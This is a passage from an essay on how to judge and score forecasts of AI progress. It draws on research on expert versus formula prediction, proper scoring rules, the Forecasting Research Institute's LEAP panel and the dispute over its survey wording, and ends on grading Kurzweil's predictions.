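| Later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

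Regression clearly beat equal weights only in the first row, where the researchers also had the most data, with 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score. In Illinois they had 90 students and 10 facts, or nine students per fact. Dawes says fitted weights become worth using at 15 or 20 cases per fact. With fewer cases, regression fits its weights to chance patterns in the data.

The second column of results explains much of the judges' poor performance. To copy a judge, a researcher finds the weights that best reproduce that judge's own predictions, without using the outcomes. The copy therefore contains no knowledge that the judge lacked, yet such copies beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is inconsistency. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same file twice,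 while a formula always gives the same answer.

For each study, Dawes drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, keeping only the direction of each fact, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, these formulas did about as well as the copies of the judges. The judges' own weights therefore added little, and their useful knowledge was which facts to look at and which way each one pointed.

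Expert knowledge is still essential. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did, so the doctors had identified the right features but lost information when they combined them.

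Experts come closer to matching formulas when the facts are reliable and the outcome is clear. Dawes describes 43 bank loan officers who looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they were right 74 per cent of the time. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80 per cent of the time, and only nine officers did better.

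### Broken legs and adjusted forecasts

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would overrule the equation, because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind it, and everyone knows that a broken leg keeps people at home.

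Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula saw too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones. With a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula helps only when the formula is wrong. If a formula is right 70 per cent of the time, a person who overrules it in 20 cases picked at random will correct about six errors and create about 14. To improve on the formula, the person has to pick cases in which it is wrong more often than right.

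Every month, business planners receive software forecasts of how much of a product their company will sell, which they can then adjust. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast helped much less often than lowering it, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

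The difference between large and small adjustments fits Meehl's example. A planner usually has a specific reason for changing a forecast a lot, such as a promotion that the software has no record of, but may change it by a few per cent only in reaction to noise or from a feeling that a forecaster ought to do something.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

Some experts do have good intuition. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often sense that a building is about to collapse. Daniel Kahneman, who spent his career studying errors of judgement, first noticed them in his own work as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

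The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with fast and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, and when researchers questioned them closely, the nurses identified signs that weren't yet in the medical literature. Someone picking shares fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any public cue that worked.

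Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected patients himself and his predictions kept coming true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because good and bad hunches feel the same. Professionals can also be expert at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor may be excellent at checking what customers owe a firm but poor at spotting fraud. Professionals often get good feedback on short-term questions, and Kahneman thinks this makes them overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

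### Political experts

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in such a setting. For almost 20 years he asked people who commented or advised on politics and economics to predict events. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. ayjay (2010) reports 82,361 predictions from 284 people, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports about 28,000 predictions. The first figure is about three times the second, perhaps because it counts each outcome separately.

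Cato Unbound reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Accuracy depended more on how people thought than on what they knew. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting pieces of information. The foxes were more accurate, changed their minds more readily, and were more likely to remember their mistakes.

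Kahneman and Klein take these results as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible. That conclusion seems too strong for questions about the next few years, which were Tetlock's main interest. Collins reports that in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, more sophisticated statistical models did far better than the experts, so the past must have held some useful information about the future that the experts failed to use.

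Later work is more favourable to experts. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), concludes that experts are probably not as uniformly bad at forecasting as Tetlock's first readers believed. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) re-examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can learn to read, so the difference roughly fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

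### The cost of energy technologies

The closest parallel to AI comes from energy, because technology follows long upward trends in a way that patients and elections don't. Energy researchers have asked experts for probability ranges for future costs and can now compare these with the actual costs.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked expert and model forecasts for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. The experts had made their forecasts between 2007 and 2016. The researchers later produced forecasts from simple models, using only data from before each forecast date. Some models used Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

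*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, a climate research institute where one of the authors works, reports that the models were more accurate than the experts. The models' middle forecast was closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Their ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they should have contained the actual cost nine times out of ten, and they did contain it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The experts' ranges were generally narrower, and wide ranges contain more outcomes whether or not the forecaster knows anything. But the experts chose the width of their ranges, so their more frequent misses still count as overconfidence.

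For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were above the actual cost in 2019, so both underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was policy and market changes across the energy sector. They warn against generalising from the result, because it covers one period and a few technologies whose costs tend to move together.

Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compares a 2015 survey of experts with later costs and finds that most experts and forecasters failed to anticipate the fall in wind power costs. But extending the long-run trend for onshore wind would also have underestimated the fall, because each doubling of capacity in the five years after the survey cut costs by two to four times as much as that trend implied.

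A new technology may have no trend to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues introduced in 2024 for this case. Experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, but they don't estimate costs. As with the biopsies, a formula combines their ratings. It is based on older technologies and gives a rate of cost decline. When the researchers tried this on solar and wind power, whose costs are already known, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

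### A yearly verdict on AI

Most of this evidence concerns tasks that people repeat hundreds of times and whose outcomes everyone accepts. Judging a year of AI progress has neither feature. AI progress also falls short on four of the requirements Kahneman and Klein list for building a good formula: a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions.

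There are too few cases to fit weights. By Dawes's rule, fitting them for just three measures, such as the three that *AI in 2025* treats as least unreliable, would require 45 to 60 years of data, but language models in their present form have existed for less than ten years.

For cases with no measurable outcome, Dawes suggested choosing measures that almost certainly increase with the desired outcome and weighting them equally. For example, a university would like to admit students who will have fulfilling careers, but nobody can define that precisely, and it would take 20 years to find out. The same approach could work for AI, since few people would deny that longer time horizons and more freelance jobs done to a customer's satisfaction are signs of progress.

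However, combining measures of AI progress raises two problems that didn't arise with Dawes's students. First, putting the measures on a common scale requires knowing how much each normally varies from year to year, which is hard to learn when the tests keep changing. Second, equal weights are safest when the measures rise and fall together. If two measures, X and Y, have a correlation of −0.5, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of only 0.5. Arguments about AI tend to arise when the measures diverge. In 2025, test scores rose quickly but, in one author's view, usefulness did not, so the verdict depended heavily on how much weight each received. No formula can settle those weights, because they depend partly on what people want from AI.

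Dawes also describes a dispute over police ammunition in Denver, in which researchers separated the two kinds of question. The police and their critics had been arguing over particular bullets. The researchers asked policymakers which qualities mattered, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities alone. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers used equal ones, and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury. All sides accepted it. They were lucky that such a bullet existed, and people reviewing a year of AI progress may not find a verdict that suits everyone. It would still help to know whether two reviewers disagree about the facts or about their importance.

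People who judge AI progress are also in a weak position, because they get little feedback on their judgements. Someone who writes an annual review makes one judgement a year and never learns whether it was right. After nine editions, the writer may have learned a great deal about AI without getting any practice at judging how fast it is progressing. A programmer who uses AI every day gets fast feedback, but only on whether the code works. METR's first trial suggests that this feedback helps little with related questions, since the developers in the trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

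This favours asking experts for parts of the answer. Epoch AI already does this when its graders mark each item on a rubric and a fixed rule adds up the marks. The psychological evidence suggests that such a total will usually be at least as good as the same graders' overall impressions, and it will certainly be more consistent. But the studies behind that evidence gave people and formulas the same facts. A reviewer of AI may know things that no index includes, and that situation is closer to Meehl's example of the professor.

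In AI, some specific facts have justified overriding the metrics, such as leaked test answers and the tasks that developers withheld from METR's second trial. A general sense that the new models are less impressive than their scores is a weaker reason, closer to the small adjustments that sales planners make to statistical forecasts.

The direction of forecasting errors in one field doesn't predict their direction in another. Sales planners raised their forecasts too readily, while energy experts expected too little progress. Cotra soon thought her time-horizon forecast for 2026 was too low, and lowering it to correct for optimism would have made it worse.

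Trend lines and people both need stable conditions to forecast well. A trend line is hard to beat while the causes behind it continue, and in energy it beat the experts even though it was wrong. But a trend can change slope, as Epoch's index did in 2024. Someone following the research closely might have seen that change coming before it showed up in the scores, but we can only learn whether anyone can do this reliably by collecting predictions before the scores arrive.

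## How to make an overall judgement scoreable

Predictions are only worth collecting if someone can later judge how good they were. "AI progress will be rapid next year" can't be scored because "rapid" has no defined threshold, so two people can agree on every fact about the year and still disagree about whether the prediction came true. It also lacks a designated judge and a probability. Without a probability, a forecaster who was nearly certain gets the same credit as one who was guessing.

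The probability is the easiest part to add, and forecasters have good methods for scoring it.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Two are in common use:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better under both rules. A forecast of 70 per cent gets a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic score is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it doesn't.

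| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The rules differ most on confident mistakes. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, so raising a wrong forecast from 99 to 99.9 per cent hardly matters. The logarithmic score has no limit, and a forecaster who gives 100 per cent to something that doesn't happen can never make up the loss. (Pretraining loss is the same calculation, applied to a model's guesses about the next token.)

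Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance. Saying 70 per cent gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90 per cent gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. If the forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when p equals q.

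The plain distance between p and o is not a proper score, though it looks simpler. Someone who believes the probability is 70 per cent would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70 per cent and only 0.30 by reporting 100 per cent, so they would do better to exaggerate.

Even a proper scoring rule needs many questions to reveal exaggeration. The forecaster who turns 70 per cent into 90 still gets a better score than an honest 70 would have whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Exaggerating worsens the score by 0.04 per question on average, and a difference that small would stand out clearly from luck only after about 80 unrelated questions. Someone who makes one overall judgement a year would need about 80 years to make that many forecasts.

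The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, asks its members several questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities and the squared error for single numbers. For ranges, it penalises errors in the two directions differently. A forecaster's 25th percentile should be too high only a quarter of the time, so the rule penalises an overshoot three times as heavily as an undershoot of the same size. The paper adds that prizes can undermine these scoring rules. If only the top few forecasters win money, a person may do better with extreme forecasts that have a small chance of coming first.

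### Breaking the verdict into narrower questions

One way to get more questions to score is to split the overall judgement into smaller ones. *AI in 2025* ends with eight disagreements that its author expected to matter in the following year. Seven are linked to markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Traders who think an event is more likely than the market price implies can buy "yes", which raises the price. The price therefore serves as the traders' combined estimate of the event's probability, and anyone can score it later.

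The seven topics cover much of the review's reasoning about capabilities. One is whether practice on tasks that a computer can check also helps with tasks that it can't. Another is whether models have become worse at some things because of how companies train them, or only because researchers are still learning to train them well. Others are how fast the time horizon is really growing, whether models are improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, and whether models are becoming more original or have merely seen something very similar to the test questions.

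These are much better targets than "progress was rapid", but several still contain words such as "mostly" and "really", and a market needs a rule for paying out. For the question about messy tasks, the rule might specify a set of tasks, an organisation to run the tests, a date, and how close the two growth rates must be, and each of those choices could change the answer.

Murphy and colleagues show that even a narrow question can need detailed rules. One LEAP question is about the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's published result settles it, but the rules also cover what happens if Epoch changes the problems, stops reporting because models have saturated the test, or finds that leaked problems have raised the scores. In some of those cases, at least three outside experts help decide.

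Another question is when AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. To decide whether AI's assistance was substantial, the institute will ask five specialists whether its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI, and go with the majority. This still requires judgement, but only about a single proof, which the specialists can examine.

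Careful wording doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. The institute dropped a question about AI in school lessons from its analysis because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

The larger difficulty is combining the parts back into an overall judgement. None of the seven markets is about whether AI became more useful, which was half of the review's verdict.

A forecaster's probabilities for the parts of a judgement don't determine the probability of the whole. Suppose "rapid progress" means that at least four of five milestones are reached, and a forecaster gives each a 60 per cent chance. If the milestones are independent, the chance of reaching at least four is 34 per cent. If they all depend on the same breakthrough and so succeed or fail together, it is 60 per cent. AI milestones are probably partly related, but few surveys include a question about how closely.

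The organiser could also ask directly for the chance of "at least four of five". That would make the verdict fully scoreable by turning it into a metric, but it would then have a metric's weaknesses, such as missing any important development that isn't among the five.

### Letting a later panel decide

The institute's other approach was to have a named group of experts give the verdict at a later date, which makes the question panel-resolved. Forecasters can predict what the group will say and be scored once it answers.

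A total of 339 experts completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons.

The first survey, in mid-2025, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Together with the instructions they filled about three and a half pages. Some of the main differences were:

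| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a major literary prize |
| Science | AI rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems | AI helps people make fast but incremental advances | AI shrinks years of research to months or less |
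| Robots at home | Can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Can do so in any US home as well as most people | Can do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counts if some AI system has it at reasonable cost and reliability, even if hardly anyone uses it. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. It plans to survey the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 and score the forecasts against the result.

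People may never agree on whether progress was rapid, but forecasts of the panel's vote can still be scored because the vote will be recorded.

It also makes the answer depend on who is on the panel. Panelists read that 40 per cent of the panel were computer scientists and 10 per cent economists, but among the 339 experts the figures were 22 and 20 per cent. This probably matters little, since the institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the professions. Gaps between the people invited and those who responded might matter more. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many are concerned about AI, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of respondents. Reweighting the forecasts to correct for this made no meaningful difference in 2025,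 but nobody can yet check whether the same will be true of the vote in 2030.

### What the 23 per cent meant

The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent. In the first version of their paper (November 2025), Murphy and colleagues reported this as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) points out that the survey asked forecasters what share of experts would choose an outcome, which is different from asking how likely the outcome is. If a forecaster predicts that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70 or 90 per cent, but it is almost certainly not 55. Bouchard also imagines asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all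 of them will know, so the share will be close to 0 or 100 per cent. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51 per cent likely might reasonably answer 100, which would reveal very little about that person's probability.

titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up the criticism and separated three things that a reader might want to know: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel will give that answer. The institute had asked for the share. A footnote described it as the panel's likely choice, and the main text presented it as the chance of rapid progress itself.

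An example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 90 per cent of the panel to say "rapid". If it doesn't, 20 per cent will say so anyway. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36.1%

The institute scores this question by squared error. The average of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error, so the panelist should answer 36 per cent. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median outcome. The share has a 77 per cent chance of being 20 per cent, so the panelist should answer 20. An honest person who believes 23 per cent could therefore answer 36 or 20, depending on the scoring rule, and would have no reason to answer 23.

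The calculation also works backwards. If a is the share expected to say "rapid" when it happens, and b the share expected to say so when it doesn't, then under squared error

belief = (answer − b) / (a − b)

With the same 90 and 20 per cent, an answer of 23 per cent implies a belief of 0.03 / 0.70, or about 4 per cent. Other views of the panel give very different results:

| Share saying "rapid" if it happens | Share saying "rapid" if it doesn't | Belief implied by an answer of 23% |
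|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 0% | 26% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

None of these rows is an estimate of what the experts believed, because the institute didn't ask them what they expected of their colleagues. The published 23 per cent is compatible with an average belief well below a tenth or above a third.

All this assumes that panelists worked out the best answer, which few people would do in the middle of a long survey. titotal thinks many probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. Some later results also fit that suspicion. In February 2026, LEAP's experts answered a shorter version of another survey with similar scenarios, and the institute reported their answers as probabilities. The median expert gave about 20 per cent to rapid progress and 24 per cent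 to slow progress, close to the previous year's averages of 23 and 28 per cent. This is weak evidence, since it compares medians with averages and views may have changed in between. If titotal is right, the original headline may have been roughly correct by accident, because the respondents made the same mistake as the people who wrote up the results.

#### The institute's reply

One of the paper's authors replied to Bouchard that asking for a prediction of the panel's answer lets the institute reward accuracy, which it can't do with a direct question about rapid progress. The author accepted from the start that the text should have said "best matching", because the closest of three scenarios may still be a poor match.

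Ezra Karger, an economist who works on LEAP, gave titotal another reason. If a stubborn panelist called Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, asking him what his colleagues will say still yields something useful, and he can earn a good score only by setting his own view aside. titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who predicts 50 per cent may think that rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will judge it correctly, or may think that the panelists will answer at random. A commenter defended the question on a ground the institute hadn't used, that people are often more candid in surveys when asked about others than about themselves.

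Karger also objected to calling the error important, since the paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the paper stood, but pointed out that only a few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were likely to quote this one.

By 2 December the institute had corrected the paper and its own summary. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of LEAP panelists will choose "rapid" as the closest match. The new sentence is accurate but much less interesting, because most readers want to know about AI, not a future survey.

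titotal suggested asking for several things: the panelist's own probability for each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that will recognise rapid progress if it happens. The institute could score the last two, and the first would show what people believe.

If there is room for only one question, the one about the panel's most common answer seems best. In the example above, "rapid" wins the vote with 90 per cent if rapid progress happens and loses with 20 per cent if it doesn't. The panelist's probability that "rapid" wins is therefore 23 per cent, the same as their probability of rapid progress. Panelists who get it wrong always shift the vote share, but they change the majority only if there are enough of them. This advantage disappears if the panelist expects a close vote.

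The choice of scenario will affect more than one set of scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that economists gave a 14 per cent chance that a rapid scenario would be the closest match in 2030, and a 47 per cent chance that a moderate one would. They also forecast the economic effects of rapid progress, including a fall from 62.6 to 59.1 per cent by 2030 in the share of US adults in work or looking for it. Nobody can fairly score that forecast without first deciding whether progress was rapid. In the paper behind that summary, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Most of that disagreement is therefore in forecasts that depend on a scenario.

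### Whether "slow" was slow

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Bouchard considers even the slow one close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and would give it less than one chance in 1,000 by the end of 2030. The survey had no option for AI that barely improves. People who see three scenarios may assume the sensible answer is somewhere in the middle, which would pull their answers upwards if the slowest scenario is already ambitious.

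Bouchard's best evidence is about robots. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress in AI, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots expected one in about ten years. Both were probably thinking of something better than the slow scenario's robot, which needs a predictable home and occasional help, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

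The author who replied to Bouchard said that "slow" was also the right choice for anyone who expected less than it described, and that panelists could understand this. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and the institute's other questions covered extreme outcomes.

In programming, progress since then has supported the panelists who thought "slow" wasn't ambitious. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours is already longer than the eight-hour jobs in the slow scenario. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it shows a problem with bundling different kinds of progress into one scenario. AI in 2030 could match the rapid scenario in programming and the slow one in housework, and the panelists would then have to decide which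 matters more, without a formula for weighing them.

The institute could test whether the scenarios biased the answers by giving half the panel a version with a scenario of almost no progress and comparing the results. Wording can have large effects. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The LEAP author thought this had more to do with the difficulty of expressing tiny probabilities than with framing, which seems fair, and said LEAP was running its own tests of framing.

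### An impact scale and a majority vote

LEAP also has a question about AI's overall importance that nobody will ever score. Panelists give a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver introduced in *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below. LEAP's version starts at level 5, a commercially successful product such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, while level 10 is for events that alter the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

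The institute told them that it wouldn't resolve this question, because the answer is inherently subjective. It offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful explanations instead.

An unscored question can still show how opinions change. LEAP repeated one after nine months, in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

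*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. These results show how hard that is. Fifteen per cent of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11 per cent moved down by more than one. Some of those who moved down may have had good reasons, but it seems unlikely that so many people learned during those months that AI would matter far less than they had thought. A good part of the movement probably came from people answering inconsistently without having changed their minds.

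The same survey included a better-designed panel-resolved question. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The detailed definition should make a close or confused vote less likely. The institute can use the Brier score because each forecast is the probability of a yes-or-no event.

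The median expert gave 80 per cent. Experts also estimated when this would happen, if it happened at all. The median answers were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

Reporting such answers is still tricky. The institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but that date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. For someone whose answers match the medians, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent some time between 2050 and 2065. A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. Outperforming the 90th percentile professional is easier, so a panel could vote yes under that definition and no under the footnote's.

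### Scoring people against one another

Another drawback of a panel-resolved question about 2050 is that nobody gets a score for decades. Some questions never get an answer, such as how much slower AI research would have been last year without AI. Researchers have developed ways to score people on such questions by comparing their answers with one another's, which forecasters call intersubjective methods. Murphy and colleagues list several that LEAP may use, but none of the questions in its first three surveys relied on one, and the institute was still running experiments to choose between them.

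Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organiser gives the same question to two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate. Each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median answer and scores better the closer the prediction is. If the other group's median is 30 per cent, a forecaster who predicted 25 has a squared error of 0.0025, and one who predicted 60 has 0.09.

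The idea is that the truth is the easiest answer for the two groups to agree on. A forecaster who expects the other group to study the evidence carefully should do the same, because that is the best way to predict what its members will conclude.

Its inventors could test this only on questions that had answers. In one experiment, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes. In another, separate teams of superforecasters produced similar estimates of how far various policies would reduce deaths from Covid-19. The first result is more valuable because it includes a check against reality, whereas two teams can agree just because they have read the same misleading study.

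The method also gives people a reason to hide what only they know. Suppose everyone outside an AI company would put the chance of some advance next year at 10 per cent, but one forecaster works there and has seen a model that nearly achieves it. The forecaster's honest answer is 80 per cent. The best score comes from answering 10, because the other group hasn't seen the model. This is a serious drawback in a field where the strongest models are often unreleased. (Some of LEAP's panelists already skip questions because they have inside information.)

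The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, treats such people better. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People then score well if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share the group predicted)

For the predicted share, Prelec used the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose a panel considers whether AI progress was faster this year than last. Everyone predicts that 25 per cent will say yes, and 40 per cent do. Those who said yes get ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, while those who said no get ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. "Yes" scores better although most people said no. A second part of the score rewards people for accurately predicting the group's answers, so they have no reason to make up their predictions.

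Honesty improves a person's expected score because people's own opinions influence what they expect of others. Someone who thinks that progress sped up has usually seen some evidence for it and will expect others to have seen it too. That person will therefore tend to think that the rest of the group underestimates how common the opinion is, so giving that opinion offers the best expected score. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy in this sense if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since.

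A survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, published by Prelec and two colleagues in 2012, provides some practical evidence. The researchers asked about dubious research practices and told some participants that a donation to charity would depend on their truth-serum score. In that group, 1.7 per cent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. Since few people would falsely confess to fraud, the higher figure is probably nearer the truth. But the psychologists knew whether they had falsified data, while panelists judging AI progress may not know the right answer even if they are honest.

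A well-informed minority can score well under this method. Prelec and others later used the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "No" is then more common than the group predicted, so it scores well even if most people said yes. Employees who have seen an unreleased model can score well for the same reason, provided the panel includes enough of them to affect the count.

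Neither method can detect a mistake that everyone shares. Most of the energy experts and the models in the last section expected costs to fall more slowly than they did. Under reciprocal scoring, an expert who had correctly predicted the faster fall would have scored worse than one who repeated the usual view. The truth serum would have helped only if a noticeable minority had expected the faster fall. If AI researchers all rely on the same few benchmarks, and those benchmarks exaggerate progress, a panel could get excellent scores even though all its members overestimate progress.

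Organisers can limit this risk by mixing unanswerable questions with ones that have a definite outcome, and checking whether the people who score well on one kind also score well on the other. If they don't, the scores on the unanswerable questions probably measure only how well people guess what their colleagues think.

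## Grading written predictions after the fact

Most predictions about AI come without probabilities. People make them in books, essays and scenarios, and years later someone checks how much came true. A scoring rule is little help here, because the grader first has to decide what the writer predicted and whether it happened.

Those decisions can change the result considerably. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009 in his 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 127 out of 147 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, then asked nine volunteers to grade predictions from the same book. He reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true".

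### Turning a text into a list of claims

A grader should take every prediction in the text, or a random sample, because people tend to remember the striking ones. Kurzweil complains about a critic who listed three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones, leaving out nearly all the rest. A fan who remembers only the successes makes the same mistake in the other direction. Armstrong started with ten of Kurzweil's predictions, chosen at random, and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one that he couldn't classify.

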